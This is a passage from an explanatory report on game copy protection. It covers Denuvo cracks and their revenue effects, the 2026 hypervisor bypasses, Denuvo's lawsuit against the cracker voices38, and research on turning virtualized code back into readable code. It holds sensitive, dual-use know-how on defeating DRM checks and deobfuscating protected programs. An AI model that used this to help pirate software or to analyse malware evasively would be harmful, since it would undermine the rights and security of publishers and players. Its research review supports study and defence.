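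Comparing the revenue of cracked and uncracked games would be unreliable if crackers chose games that were selling unusually well or badly. According to TechSpot, Volckmann used the randomness of the cracks to avoid this problem. Some games are cracked in their first week, others after months, and some never. If this timing is unrelated to how well a game would have sold, the games still uncracked in a given week can be used to estimate what the cracked ones would have earned without a crack.

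The revenue lost to a crack depends heavily on when it appears. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) summarizes the loss as about 20% of total revenue for a crack in the release week, about 5% for one in week six, and almost nothing for one in week twelve, when little revenue is left to lose. For a game that would have earned $10 million uncracked, a crack in the first week costs the publisher about $2 million, and one in the sixth about $500,000. Delaying the crack by those five weeks therefore saves about $1.5 million, or an average of $300,000 a week.

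heise's *Games* gives the loss over the first twelve weeks as 15% on average and 20% at the median, while TechSpot describes the 15% as the share of average total revenue that Denuvo protected. Volckmann concludes that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for longer than three months, since some players dislike it enough to avoid a game. Many publishers already remove it some months after the launch.

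Reviews are an imperfect substitute for sales, because a crack may change which people buy a game as well as how many, and some kinds of buyers write more reviews than others. The sample also has only a handful of cracks in any one week, so the figure for week six depends on the model Volckmann fitted as well as the data. Above all, he compared games whose Denuvo protection had failed with games whose protection still held, not with similar games sold without Denuvo. A publisher therefore can't judge from the 20% whether Denuvo is worth buying, because that figure leaves out Denuvo's fee and any customers who refuse to buy a game that has it.

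Volckmann also looked for features that would predict a quick crack and found none. Neither more expensive nor better-liked games were cracked sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* adds the condition that cracking groups had to be interested in the game. Among games that did interest them, extra popularity seems to have made no difference to how quickly a crack appeared.

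### Strong protection or too few attackers?

The cracks of 2026 suggest that many of the longest times in the table are due to a shortage of attackers, not strong protection.

On 22 May 2026 voices38 cracked the Denuvo protection on both *LEGO Batman*, which came out that day, and *Mafia: The Old Country*, which had been out for 287 days. *Mafia* probably lasted longer because voices38 hadn't got to it sooner, rather than because its protection was much stronger, though it's possible that the two publishers had used Denuvo very differently.

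Similarly, on 5 September voices38 released five cracks after a three-week break, including those for *Persona 3 Reload* and *Star Wars Outlaws*. *Persona 3 Reload* had lasted 210 days longer, but only because it came out 210 days earlier. Sobiraj believes that voices38 has written a set of tools and keeps adapting it to different generations of Denuvo. If so, the games were cracked together because the tools were ready, though Sobiraj expects that most of the work is still manual.

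A game's protection does not weaken with age. Unless an update had changed it, the code that voices38 attacked in 2026 was the same code that customers had downloaded years before. When many old games are cracked within a few months, the cause must be a change in the number of attackers, the hours they spend or the tools they have.

Strong protection does sometimes delay a crack. *Assassin's Creed Origins* lasted about 100 days at a time when other Denuvo games were lasting less than one. Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation, because the game was famous and the group that eventually cracked it was active throughout. The extra layers, VMProtect and Ubisoft's own check, probably delayed the crack, although nobody can tell from one game how much each contributed. *Just Cause 3* is also good evidence of strong protection, because a skilled group tried to crack it and gave up. Crackers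 rarely announce their failures, so for most games that lasted a long time, outsiders don't know whether anyone had tried to crack them.

Short times are more informative than long ones, because the time from release to crack is an upper limit on how long the attack took, unless the cracker had an early copy or had prepared on a demo. Barring those exceptions, a crack on day 1 shows that somebody with the right tools and experience could break the protection within a day. If the crack appeared on day 736, we can't tell from the date whether the work took two years or an afternoon.

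A queue could form because, as Sobiraj writes, few people can currently remove Denuvo. He finds hardly any competition for voices38. RUNE, the only other release group he found active, was publishing games that no longer had Denuvo. He also considers 0xZeOn, who used to fix faults in Empress's cracks, worth watching. On 6 September 2026, 0xZeOn released a crack of *Far Cry 5*, which CPY had first cracked in April 2018.

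People with these skills can also earn a salary in computer security, whereas voices38 asks for donations in cryptocurrency and, according to Sobiraj, has used some of the money to buy computers for testing. So few people do this work that the times for every game on the market can lengthen when one person retires or shorten when one person starts, and either change would look the same as a change in the quality of the protection.

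### Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38

On 14 September 2026, Denuvo tried to reduce the number of attackers by suing voices38 in a federal court in California, accusing the cracker of bypassing its protection on 26 games. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them. It relies instead on a part of American copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks and allows anyone harmed by this to sue. Denuvo wants damages and an order barring voices38 from cracking its protection in any game, including future games. Van der Sar knows of no earlier case in which Denuvo sued a cracker in an American court.

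The 26 games range from *Shining Resonance Refrain*, released on PC in 2018, to *007 First Light*, released in 2026. Half came out in 2021 or earlier, and these look more like a backlog than games whose protection had withstood five years of serious attack. The list isn't a record of first cracks, because it includes *Hogwarts Legacy*, which Empress had cracked in 2023. It was also out of date when Denuvo filed it, because voices38 had just released cracks for *Persona 3 Reload* and *Star Wars Outlaws*.

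DenuvOwO, a group that specialized in bypasses, was the first to stop, although the lawsuit did not name it. It announced its end two weeks later, according to a 28 September report by Sobiraj (2026), *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*. One member had cited legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). If new games now last longer, it may be because this group disbanded, not because Denuvo improved.

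voices38 was less impressed. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) quotes the cracker's reply on Reddit: "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal." Denuvo did not know whom it was suing, and had only a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven accounts on Steam that it believed belonged to the cracker. It first asked the three companies for information directly. Valve, which runs Steam, and Reddit refused to share user data without a legal order, and Discord did not answer, as Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions*, reported in October.

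On 16 October the court allowed Denuvo to demand the data, but the replies didn't identify the cracker either. Van der Sar describes them in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. Discord had only a deleted account with no email address, phone number or IP address. Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve supplied records for all seven accounts, but each had a different email address, the billing names differed, and the billing and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States. One account's name had been changed to "[deleted]" on the day the court gave permission.

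In November Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days to follow up the email and internet addresses in Valve's records and the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes for donations. So far the lawsuit has coincided with the end of the best-known group making bypasses, but voices38, the most productive person removing Denuvo, has kept releasing cracks, starting with *Atomfall* in October. The latest, for *Phantom Blade Zero*, appeared in November under a new Reddit account that spells "voices38" with a zero.

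## Can a protector be beaten without being understood?

Since December 2025, attackers have defeated Denuvo in dozens of games without understanding the code it hides. They use a hypervisor, software that sits beneath the operating system, to give the game false information about the computer. The attack leaves the game's own code unchanged, so it is a bypass rather than a removal crack.

### A layer beneath Windows

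A hypervisor ordinarily lets one computer run several operating systems at once, each as if it had the machine to itself. Windows includes one called Hyper-V. Processors enforce levels of privilege known as rings. Ordinary programs run in ring 3, and so does Denuvo, as Tom's Hardware notes. The core of Windows runs in ring 0, and a hypervisor runs one level further down, in what engineers call ring −1. Software at one level can control the levels above it but has no reliable way to inspect those below.

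Denuvo's licence ticket works only on a computer with the right fingerprint, so the game has to request facts about the machine while it runs. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) explains that the hypervisor intercepts these requests and returns false data. The checks then give the same result as on the computer the ticket was made for.

Obfuscation does little to prevent this, because the interpreter can't supply such facts itself. A protector can hide a request in junk code and encrypt everything the program does with the answer, but the request still has to reach the real processor, where the hypervisor can answer it.

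The made-up racing game shows how much work this saves. Its cars had −96 wheels when someone copied it from a computer with serial number 100 to one with serial number 200. If a hypervisor makes the second computer report 100, the cars have four wheels and the copy runs normally. If the publisher has hidden 1,000 numbers this way, anyone making a removal crack has to find all 1,000 places in the code and restore the right values. The hypervisor still has to supply only one serial number for all 1,000 subtractions to come out right.

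### From one demonstration to an empty list

A collective named MKDev released the first demonstration, for *Persona 5 Royal*, in December 2025 and explained how it worked. According to Tom's Hardware, the method relied on public documentation, and several other groups soon used it. The first notable result was a bypass for *Borderlands 4*.

*Resident Evil Requiem* followed on 27 February 2026, one hour after its release. In March, the protection on *Crimson Desert* and *Life is Strange: Reunion* lasted less than a day. The method also worked on older games that crackers had left alone, such as *Assassin's Creed Shadows*. TechSpot wrote that DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the bypasses, was releasing tens of them a day. Sobiraj puts the group's total at just over 60 games when it disbanded in September, so that pace can't have lasted long.

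In April, a bypass for Capcom's *Pragmata* appeared before the game's release. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* puts it two days before, while DSOGaming reported it the day before. Somebody must have had an early copy, which Denuvo is not designed to prevent, but that copy was still protected by Denuvo.

Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) reports that on 27 April, a list of Denuvo games that nobody had yet cracked or bypassed reached zero. The piracy community keeps the list on CrackWatch, a Reddit forum. The list leaves out virtual-reality games and any game that needs a connection to a server, so the claim covers only ordinary single-player games. It also counts a bypass the same as a removal crack. Still, the community had little reason to exaggerate to its own members, who would quickly notice if a game reported as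 cracked or bypassed didn't run.

Several games of 2026 have had both a bypass and a removal crack, which allows a comparison on the same protected code:

| Game | Release | First bypass | First removal crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Resident Evil Requiem* | 27 Feb 2026 | 1 hour after release | about 6 weeks after release |
| *Crimson Desert* | Mar 2026 | release day | early Aug 2026 |
| *Pragmata* | Apr 2026 | 1–2 days before release | about a month after release |
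| *LEGO Batman* | 22 May 2026 | before early access | release day |

The removal crack for *Resident Evil Requiem* took about a thousand times as long as the bypass. This ratio overstates the difference in labour, since voices38 has a queue of games to work through and less reason to hurry when a free copy is already circulating. Still, every removal crack in the table except the one for *LEGO Batman* took about a month or longer, while all four bypasses came before release or within a day of it.

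### What players give up

A bypass saves the attacker work, but everyone who uses it has to turn off some of their computer's protections. Windows normally refuses to load a driver, the kind of software that works closely with the hardware, unless a recognized party has signed it. Players have to switch off this rule, along with features that protect the core of Windows from tampering. Early versions of the bypass also required them to disable Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the computer, but later versions did not.

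Irdeto warns that this exposes players to malware. The company has an obvious interest in frightening them, but an administrator of the pirates' own forum also told users that a flaw in the hypervisor could give an intruder "maximum and undetectable access" to their computer, even if the hypervisor's makers are honest. TorrentFreak knew of no major incident by the end of March. Tom's Hardware points out that players can switch the protections back on after a game but doubts that many will.

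The first bypasses also ran poorly on Intel processors. The removal crack for *Resident Evil Requiem* ran faster and used less memory than the bypassed version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo properly cracked in Resident Evil*.

FitGirl, who compresses pirated games to make them easier to download, at first refused to handle hypervisor bypasses, saying that no game was worth the possible damage. She changed her position once players no longer had to disable Secure Boot. She now labels these releases and promises to replace each one when a removal crack appears.

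A bypass on release day may therefore cost publishers less than a removal crack would. Volckmann's estimate of a 20% loss of revenue comes from games released before 2023, when players did not have to weaken Windows security to use a free copy. Some people who would have downloaded one of those cracks will not use a bypass, though nobody yet knows how many.

### Irdeto's updates and the 14-day checks

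Daniel Butschek, Irdeto's head of communications, told TorrentFreak in March that the company was already working on updated versions for the affected games. He promised that the updates would not slow games down and that Denuvo itself would not move into ring −1, but he did not say how the updates would work.

TorrentFreak suggests that Denuvo could check the processor's identifiers for signs of an unfamiliar hypervisor, or measure how long the processor takes to respond, since a request that passes through a hypervisor takes longer. But a hypervisor can falsify the identifiers, and ordinary PCs often run Windows on top of Hyper-V, so a game that refused to run above any hypervisor would lock out paying customers. Kirigiri, one of the people releasing the bypasses, has argued that Denuvo will never be able to detect them properly. That is partly a boast, and there is some evidence that Irdeto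 can at least slow the attackers down. TechSpot reported in the spring that *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection* took a few days to bypass instead of hours.

Another response moves part of the check off the player's computer. In late April, three games from the publisher 2K, *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*, reportedly began requiring players to connect to a server every 14 days for a new ticket, without which the game won't start. Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* credits the discovery to Andreh, a developer of the bypass. Previously, a game needed a new ticket only after a significant change to the computer, according to Tech4Gamers' *2K Adds Mandatory 14-Day Checks To PC Games Following Denuvo Cracks*.

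Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been bypassed in all single player games it previously protected* calls this check impossible for a hypervisor to imitate. A hypervisor can falsify what the computer reports about itself, but a new ticket has to come from Denuvo's server, and presumably nothing on the player's computer contains the secret needed to make one. A removal crack could still cut out the code that demands the ticket, but making one is the slow work that the hypervisor had let attackers skip. The check also prevents someone who bought the game from playing it during three weeks without internet, and nobody can play it if the server closes for good.

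### Have newer games lasted longer?

Games released in the months after Irdeto's promise did not last noticeably longer. In May, DSOGaming reported a hypervisor bypass for *LEGO Batman* about four hours before paid early access began. *007 First Light* came out five days after *LEGO Batman* with what DSOGaming describes as the latest version of Denuvo, and voices38 released a removal crack 13 days later.

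*Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced* could also be played for free before its release on 9 July. Tom's Hardware's *Cracked version of Assassin’s Creed Black Flag Resynced leaked* says the copy had circulated since 7 June, but its headline says "days prior", so the writer probably meant 7 July. The article doesn't name the method, but it was probably a bypass, because DSOGaming reported that voices38's crack, which removes the protection, came more than a month after release. Bypass developers also released new versions of the older bypasses for *Crimson Desert* and *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, according to PlayGround.ru's *Вышли новые версии гипервизор-обхода Denuvo для Assassin's Creed Shadows и Crimson Desert*.

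These cases rule out a general return to the weeks of protection that publishers used to get. They don't prove that the updates failed, because Irdeto has not said which games received them, and a publisher may ship a game with an older version of the protection.

How quickly new bypasses appear is less clear from October onwards. DenuvOwO had disbanded by then, and later press coverage, such as *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026), has dealt mainly with the lawsuit and with removal cracks. One forum user suspected that DenuvOwO's releases contain the source code of the bypass, so other people may take over from the group.

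### Removing both protectors from *Assassin's Creed Mirage*

In September 2026 the group RUNE took a much more laborious approach. It released a copy of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* and said it had removed both Denuvo and VMProtect entirely. The announcement came around 19 September, about 1,080 days after the game came out on 5 October 2023.

RUNE says it had to cut out and then restore thousands of functions to remove VMProtect (Petryszyn, 2026, *Hakerzy całkowicie usunęli Denuvo z Assassin's Creed Mirage. Gra działa lepiej*). It then deleted Denuvo from the game's files. RUNE did not say how long this took, and we can't infer it from the 1,080 days because nobody knows when the group started.

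Pirates could already play the game for free by then. voices38 had released a removal crack in March, and 3DM's *已被传统方式破解！ 《刺客信条：幻景》D加密首次被虚拟机攻破* (2026) reported the first hypervisor bypass in June. Most crackers would have had no reason to continue, but according to Kicevski's *Assassin's Creed Mirage Crack Removes Denuvo and VMProtect* (2026), RUNE presented its version as a proof of concept.

Kicevski writes that Denuvo continues to run in the background in voices38's recent work, although press reports often say that voices38 "removes" it. Petryszyn also says that voices38 got around the protection in *Mirage* without deleting it. These are still removal cracks as this report uses the term, because voices38 alters the game so that the checks no longer stop it. But a cracker can neutralize a check and leave most of the virtualized code as unreadable as before, whereas RUNE had to replace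 that code with code that runs without the interpreter.

RUNE's version also provides the comparison that the dispute over Denuvo's speed had lacked, the same game with and without protection. The site DSOGaming ran both on one computer, and Kicevski reports the results in frames per second:

| Resolution | Protected, average | RUNE's version, average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 109 | 111 | 1.8% |
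| 1080p | 184 | 188 | 2.2% |
| 720p | 212 | 218 | 2.8% |

The gain is largest at 720p, where drawing the picture takes the least work and the processor matters most. That is where one would expect protection to slow the game. Both versions stuttered as the player moved through the world, so neither protector seems to be the main cause of the stuttering. In another test, the gain was larger, with the lowest frame rate rising from 162 to 186, but that test compared RUNE's version with voices38's crack, not with the game customers buy.

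### Defeating a check and understanding a program

RUNE probably automated most of the work, because restoring 3,000 functions by hand at an hour each would take 75 working weeks. A tool for this has to reproduce exactly what VMProtect's interpreter does with each invented instruction, but it doesn't have to identify what a function is for. It can restore the code that makes a guard notice the player in the same way as the code that moves the water, and RUNE may never find out which is which. So even this removal, the most thorough in the public record of Denuvo games, is far from a full account of the game.

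A hypervisor bypass requires much less. Its makers need to know everything the protection requests from its surroundings, but almost nothing about what the protected code computes. The best evidence is that one method worked on DenuvOwO's roughly 60 games, even though they contain different hidden code and the protector generates a new interpreter for every build. If the attackers had needed to read that code, each game would have been a large new task, but many took only hours. TorrentFreak adds that the same kind of bypass works on copy protection other than Denuvo.

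However, the bypass has to supply every fact about the computer that the game uses. If the game uses 30 facts and the bypass gets 29 right, every hidden number that depends on the thirtieth will be wrong, and the game may crash in the third level with no sign of the cause. This probably explains some of the early trouble on Intel machines, and why developers had to keep issuing new versions. But a list of 30 facts is short, and the attacker can test it by playing the game while ignoring nearly all of the code that uses those facts, which may run to millions of instructions.

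An attacker may also understand a check and still be unable to defeat it without altering the program. Someone who knew every detail of how a game examines its 14-day ticket could not produce a new ticket without the server's secret, and would have to alter the game instead.

The times of a few hours in 2026 therefore measure how long it takes to satisfy a protector's checks, and can't be used to estimate how long it takes to read the code behind them. Only the reading matters for trained weights, because anyone with a network's weights and a suitable computer can already run it without passing a licence check. A bypass wouldn't help them understand what the weights compute.

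## How is virtualized code turned back into readable code?

An analyst can devirtualize code by learning the interpreter's custom language and translating the bytecode, or by following what the interpreter does to the program's data without working out how the interpreter works. Researchers started with translation but have mostly moved to following the data, because vendors keep changing their interpreters.

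### Learning the invented language

The invented language changes with each build but follows a common template, which Rolles exploited against VMProtect in 2009. A skilled analyst first worked out what the interpreter can do, which is necessary only once per protector. For each protected program, the analyst then had to find where the virtualized code began, and a tool identified the handlers.

In VMProtect's demonstration version, the handlers were the same in every program and only their order changed. The paid version scattered junk among a handler's real instructions but left the real ones intact, so a text search could still find them. Once the handlers were identified, the tool could list the bytecode as readable instructions.

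That listing was correct but tedious, since nearly every line moved a value to or from the stack. Rolles therefore translated it into an intermediate form, a simple notation that spells out every step, and applied standard compiler simplifications. In his example, 16 lines changed the stack pointer, the register that marks where the stack ends. Matching each push with its pop and adding up the constants left three lines, two that only stored flags and one that subtracted 84 from the pointer.

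The original code, which Rolles prints for comparison, subtracts 88. The simplification seems to leave out the change of 4 in the pointer when a value is pushed. Such a mistake is easy to miss in a long listing. The method would also have failed if VMProtect had rewritten its handlers instead of padding them. Rolles suggested comparing handlers by what they compute instead of how they look, but left that to later work.

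### Recording a run and cutting it down

A trace is a record of every machine instruction that a program executes in one run. It shows the decrypted bytecode running, so an analyst doesn't need to know how the decryption was designed. The drawback is that a trace can be millions of lines long.

*VMHunt* (Xu, Ming and colleagues, 2018) found the virtualized parts of a trace by looking for places where a program saves all its registers and later restores them, as it must when it enters and leaves an interpreter. It then worked backwards from the values that the virtualized code passed to the rest of the program, and kept only the instructions that contributed to those values.

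They tried this on six ordinary programs, each with two areas virtualized by Code Virtualizer. The trace of the text-search program grep had 1,072,446 instructions, of which 299,186 belonged to the virtualized areas. The tool cut these to 1,613. Across the six programs, the virtualized areas shrank by a factor of 129 to 185. (The paper speaks of a reduction to about a ten-thousandth, but that compares the result with the whole trace, most of which was never virtualized, and even then its table gives only between a 640th and a 2,060th.)

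Symbolic execution turned the remaining code into formulas. A theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical statements, confirmed that the formulas were equivalent to the unprotected code. This check would have caught an error such as an 84 in place of an 88.

The method also worked on a piece of ransomware whose author had virtualized the code that generated the key to victims' files. In the recovered formula, the key depended only on the time the ransomware started, so a victim who knew that time could calculate it. One of the formula's four parts was the time plus 1, which the protector had spread over ten additions and subtractions of constants.

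But a trace contains only the code that ran. If an analyst traces the photo editor with a wrong licence number, the trace shows how the editor refuses it but not what the editor does after a correct one. Li and colleagues also later found that when the tool searched for virtualized areas, the decoy entries and exits in Oreans' products made it miss the real ones.

### Keeping only what depends on the input

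*Symbolic deobfuscation* (Salwan, Bardin and Potet, 2018) separates the program from its interpreter by finding which calculations depend on the user's input. Suppose a trace computes (1 + 2) × (x + (6 XOR 3)), where x is the user's input. The tool keeps x as an unknown and works out everything else, which leaves 3 × (x + 5). The interpreter's own calculations disappear in the same way, because looking up a handler gives the same answer whatever the user types.

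To cover code that the first run missed, the tool uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. For each branch, the solver looks for an input that would make the program take the other side. The tool traces the program again with each new input, joins the formulas and compiles them into a new program that contains no interpreter.

The researchers tested this on 20 hash functions, which scramble an input into a number and resemble the code that companies often protect. They protected each function in 46 ways with Tigress, an obfuscator made by academics. All 920 recovered programs gave the right output on some 4,000 test inputs. The recovered programs were 29% smaller than the originals on average, partly because the tool had already done the setup calculations. The tool also solved 25 of 35 puzzles in a public challenge by the makers of Tigress, including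 20 still listed as open.

Hash functions suit this method unusually well because most of them follow the same path for every input. A function with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has up to about a million paths, and the researchers promise complete results only for functions with fewer than about a hundred. Their tool also can't handle code whose input determines where it reads or writes memory.

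Commercial products were harder to devirtualize. In *VMProtect Devirtualization*, Salwan (2022) protected a function that only XORs two numbers. The protected version executed 12,462 instructions, which his tool reduced to a single XOR. But VMProtect disguises its conditional jumps, so for a function with one branch, Salwan had to add markers to find the condition, and he says these markers are not really accurate. When Kim and colleagues ran the tool on threaded VMProtect code, it timed out on two of six small samples, both of which contained a branch and some arithmetic.

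### Guessing a formula from inputs and outputs

Salwan's tool first recovered the XOR as a complicated formula of NOT, AND and OR operations. A further step, called program synthesis, reduced this formula to an equivalent XOR. Syntia, a tool from 2017, had already applied program synthesis to the handlers of virtualized programs.

Synthesis runs the code on various inputs, records the outputs and searches for a short formula that fits them all. Suppose a handler receives 12 and 3 and returns 15. Addition, OR and XOR all fit. If the handler then returns 8 for 12 and 4, only XOR still fits, because addition would give 16 and OR would give 12. The search uses only inputs and outputs, so it works the same whether the handler's code is three lines or three thousand. This makes synthesis useful against disguised arithmetic.

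The result is still a guess, because a handler that behaves differently for one input in four billion will almost certainly pass every test, and a licence check may well contain such an exception. The search also becomes much harder as the true formula gets longer, so synthesis works better on single handlers than on whole functions. Li and colleagues add that the analyst must choose the inputs and settings by hand.

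### Feeding the protector known code

Commercial protectors are the obvious target for reusable tools. In 13,512 malware reports from three years, Li and colleagues found that nearly 99% of the virtualized samples used a commercial product. Anyone who has a copy of the product can protect their own program and examine the result. Codebreakers do something similar when they get an opponent to encrypt a message the codebreakers chose.

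The translation of a single instruction is hard to find in a trace that may run to more than 100,000 lines. To find it, Li and colleagues placed the instruction they wanted to study between two instructions that protectors leave untranslated. These two stay visible in the trace and mark where the translation begins and ends. They then removed everything that didn't contribute to the expected result, and used symbolic execution to check that the remaining formula matched the original instruction.

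This yielded 1,915 verified translation rules for four commercial products. The researchers used them to build 5,745 small protected programs with known answers and tested three earlier tools, including Syntia and the one by Xu and colleagues. All three fell short on current commercial protectors. The tools' designers had based their heuristics on a limited number of examples, and the heuristics failed on cases those examples didn't include.

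With the attack, studying a new version takes much less work, but the result is a set of rules for translating the code rather than a translated program. An analyst still needs another tool to apply those rules to a program whose contents are unknown.

### Letting a compiler collapse the interpreter

In 2021, Back Engineering matched VMProtect 2's handlers to processor instructions. IDontCode and naci advise against this approach in their May 2026 work on Themida. They found that a small change by the vendor to the handlers, their numbering or the way the interpreter selects them can break a tool that relies on such matches for a whole range of versions, and that the failure can be silent.

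Their current method uses as little knowledge of the interpreter as possible. Starting where the program enters the virtualized function, the tool translates the interpreter's machine code into an intermediate form, then simplifies the result with ordinary compiler optimizations. These work because the bytecode of a finished program never changes, so most of the interpreter's calculations have fixed answers, which compilers are good at working out in advance.

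The optimizations depend on one another. In the simplified example of encrypted bytecode from earlier, the key was 0101 and the next piece of bytecode was 0110. If handler 3 adds the photo editor's serial number and licence number, the simplification goes like this:

| Simplification | Result in the example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the bytecode as a constant | The next piece is always 0110 | The tool can decrypt it |
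| Calculate with constants | 0110 XOR 0101 = 0011, or 3 | The tool knows which table entry to read |
| Read the table of handlers | Entry 3 holds the address of the adding handler | The jump has a known destination |
| Follow the jump | The tool translates the adding handler | The next piece of bytecode comes into view, and the cycle repeats |
| Connect each stored value to its later use | The handler adds the two numbers directly | Nothing reads the virtual stack any more |
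| Delete unused results | The decryption, table lookup and stack writes disappear | Only the addition remains |

The tool never needs to recognize that the handler performs an addition. It keeps the addition because the two numbers are unknown and later code uses their sum.

The cycle stops when a jump has more than one real destination, for example when the program does one thing for a valid licence and another for an invalid one. The tool then needs information about how this protector builds a conditional jump. It also needs some specific information about calls and exits from the interpreter, but IDontCode and naci say that general optimizations do the vast majority of the devirtualization. The method doesn't support functions that reserve a variable amount of stack memory while running, but they consider such functions rare in virtualized code.

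The idea has predecessors. Zimperium, a mobile security company, describes research that simplified obfuscated code with LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, without assuming anything about how the obfuscation worked. *Static and Generic Deobfuscation and Devirtualization with LLVM*, slides on a public tool called Mergen, includes as an example a mathematical function protected with VMProtect 3.8. *Loki* reports a simple test of why this works, in which just deleting instructions whose results go unused shortened the handlers of VMProtect and Themida by at least half, at both their fastest and strongest settings.

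IDontCode and naci say their engine can put the simplified code back into the program in a form almost identical to the original, and that the technique also works on VMProtect and four other obfuscators. *Deobfuscation and Analysis of Ring-1.io* is the best example of its use on software that somebody else had protected. Back Engineering examined several Themida-protected programs from a seller of game cheats, including one that runs before Windows starts. The group recovered enough of that program's critical functions to study how it behaves, but describes the deobfuscation as partial. The report is good evidence that the approach works in practice, though it gives no success rate.

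### How much the interpreter adds

Several research groups have counted how many instructions replace the original ones:

| Test | Protector | Original instructions | Protected instructions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | VMProtect 3.5.1 | 3 | 5,466 | 1,822 times |
| Kim and colleagues | VMProtect 3.5.1 | 20 | 15,262 | 763 times |
| Xu and colleagues | Code Virtualizer, Tiger White | 4 | 81,952 to 97,644 | 20,488 to 24,411 times |
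| Li and colleagues | Code Virtualizer, Tiger Black | 1 | 172,663 on average | 172,663 times |

Kim and colleagues report a range of roughly 950 to 1,800 times, which doesn't match the 763 calculated from their table. The growth is smaller for 20 instructions than for 3 because the lines for entering and leaving the interpreter are added only once. If every instruction adds about the same number of lines, the 17 additional ones added 576 each, and the entry and exit account for about 3,700. The Code Virtualizer figures look far worse, but Xu and colleagues found that a fake dispatch loop produced about 90% of the lines in their test. A tool that recognizes the loop can discard them all at once.

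VMPredator, the tool Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, finds handlers in a trace by looking for writes to the virtual registers and stack, since every handler has to store its result there. It reduced the 5,466 lines to 832 in 90 seconds and the 15,262 lines to 2,461 in 194 seconds. A solver confirmed that the results were equivalent to the original code in 1,048 of 1,051 tests with 20 instructions. In the other three, the tool had replaced some deeply nested calculations with constants.

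These results are accurate but not yet easy to read. The tool leaves 277 lines per original instruction in the short test and 123 in the longer one. It can combine those lines into a formula for each final value, which is clearer, but it does not yet recover a program's branches.

### Branches that a trace never visits

Finding inputs that reach every branch can be impossible in practice. *Pushan* (Sudhir, Basque and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that prints "Correct!" only if the hash of the user's number equals a stored value. Hash functions can be designed to make such a number hard to find. A standard solver failed to find one in three hours, even when given the unprotected program.

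The tool avoids the problem by analyzing the program without running it. It maps the possible routes through the code, which requires finding the two places a branch can lead, but not which inputs lead to each. It labels each location with both the position in the interpreter and the position in the bytecode. If the program uses the same addition handler at bytecode positions 10 and 50, the tool treats these as two separate places, which begins to reveal the original program's structure.

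The tool examines each place once per round, so loops don't multiply the work. But a loop counter that starts at 0 can make the exit look unreachable in the first round. When the tool returns to the start of the loop with a different counter value, it marks the counter as unknown and finds the exit in the next round.

The researchers protected each of 14 functions once with VMProtect and once with Themida, for 28 tests. The recovered map matched the original exactly in 17 of them. The least accurate map, for an image library function protected with Themida, was 47% similar to the original. The tool also produced readable code for 988 of 1,000 functions protected with Tigress, and the code for 956 of them passed all 100 input tests.

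Sudhir and colleagues also ran the 2018 tool by Salwan and colleagues on the Tigress functions. It finished 647 of them within three days and recovered the exact map for 68, compared with 643 of the same 647 for the new tool. Counting exact maps understates how well the older tool works, because it writes out each repetition of a loop separately and so can return a program that behaves correctly but has a different map.

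Here too, the recovered code is only relatively readable. A 12-line function became 75 lines when recovered from VMProtect and 40 when recovered from Themida, and the tool doesn't simplify disguised arithmetic. The researchers also analyzed a VMProtect-protected program that had been in a public malware database since 2018, and recovered 476 lines for its one virtualized function. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, condensed these to about 30 and identified a random number generator, which the program used to decrypt a script. The program was actually a crack for a disk utility.

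### Nested interpreters, whole programs and new versions

Nesting one interpreter inside another slows the attack but doesn't require a different method. The analysis time of Salwan and colleagues' tool grew in proportion to the length of the trace. For the hash function MD5, one interpreter made the program 10 times slower, two made it 100 times slower and three 6,800 times. The researchers analyzed two levels on a laptop, which took about 70 minutes in the hardest case, and three on a rented server. The attacker only has to do the slow analysis once, whereas the customer's program is slower every time it runs. There is little evidence on commercial products, as Xu and colleagues tested nesting on only one block of code.

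Nobody has published a test in which a tool restores a whole commercial program and researchers check the result against the original. The functions that Sudhir and colleagues protected with commercial protectors had between 15 and 274 instructions. Vendors recommend virtualizing only selected functions, so an attacker rarely needs to restore more than those, but a large game may contain thousands of them. RUNE's version of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* suggests that restoring that many is possible, though RUNE has explained little about its method.

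The academic results also lag behind the products. Sudhir and colleagues tested Themida 3.1.1.0 and VMProtect 3.5.0, because compliance rules prevented them from buying a newer version of VMProtect. VMProtect had reached at least version 3.9.4 by January 2026, when Zou and colleagues measured how much it slows programs down. Sudhir's team turned off every protection except virtualization and assumed that someone had already undone any packing. A vendor who has read their paper could make fixed values look variable, which they admit would add false branches to the map or hide real ones.

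Machine learning may help analysts identify the parts of an unfamiliar interpreter. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code Through Automated Data Generation*, trained a small language model to label pieces of code as handlers, dispatchers, entries or exits, with up to 99.8% accuracy. They tested the model only on Tigress, and its labels don't explain what each handler computes.

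### Building a tool once and using it again

The time that a finished tool needs is modest:

| Tool | Time per program or function | What it processed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 17 to 29 minutes, after recording the trace | One run of an ordinary program |
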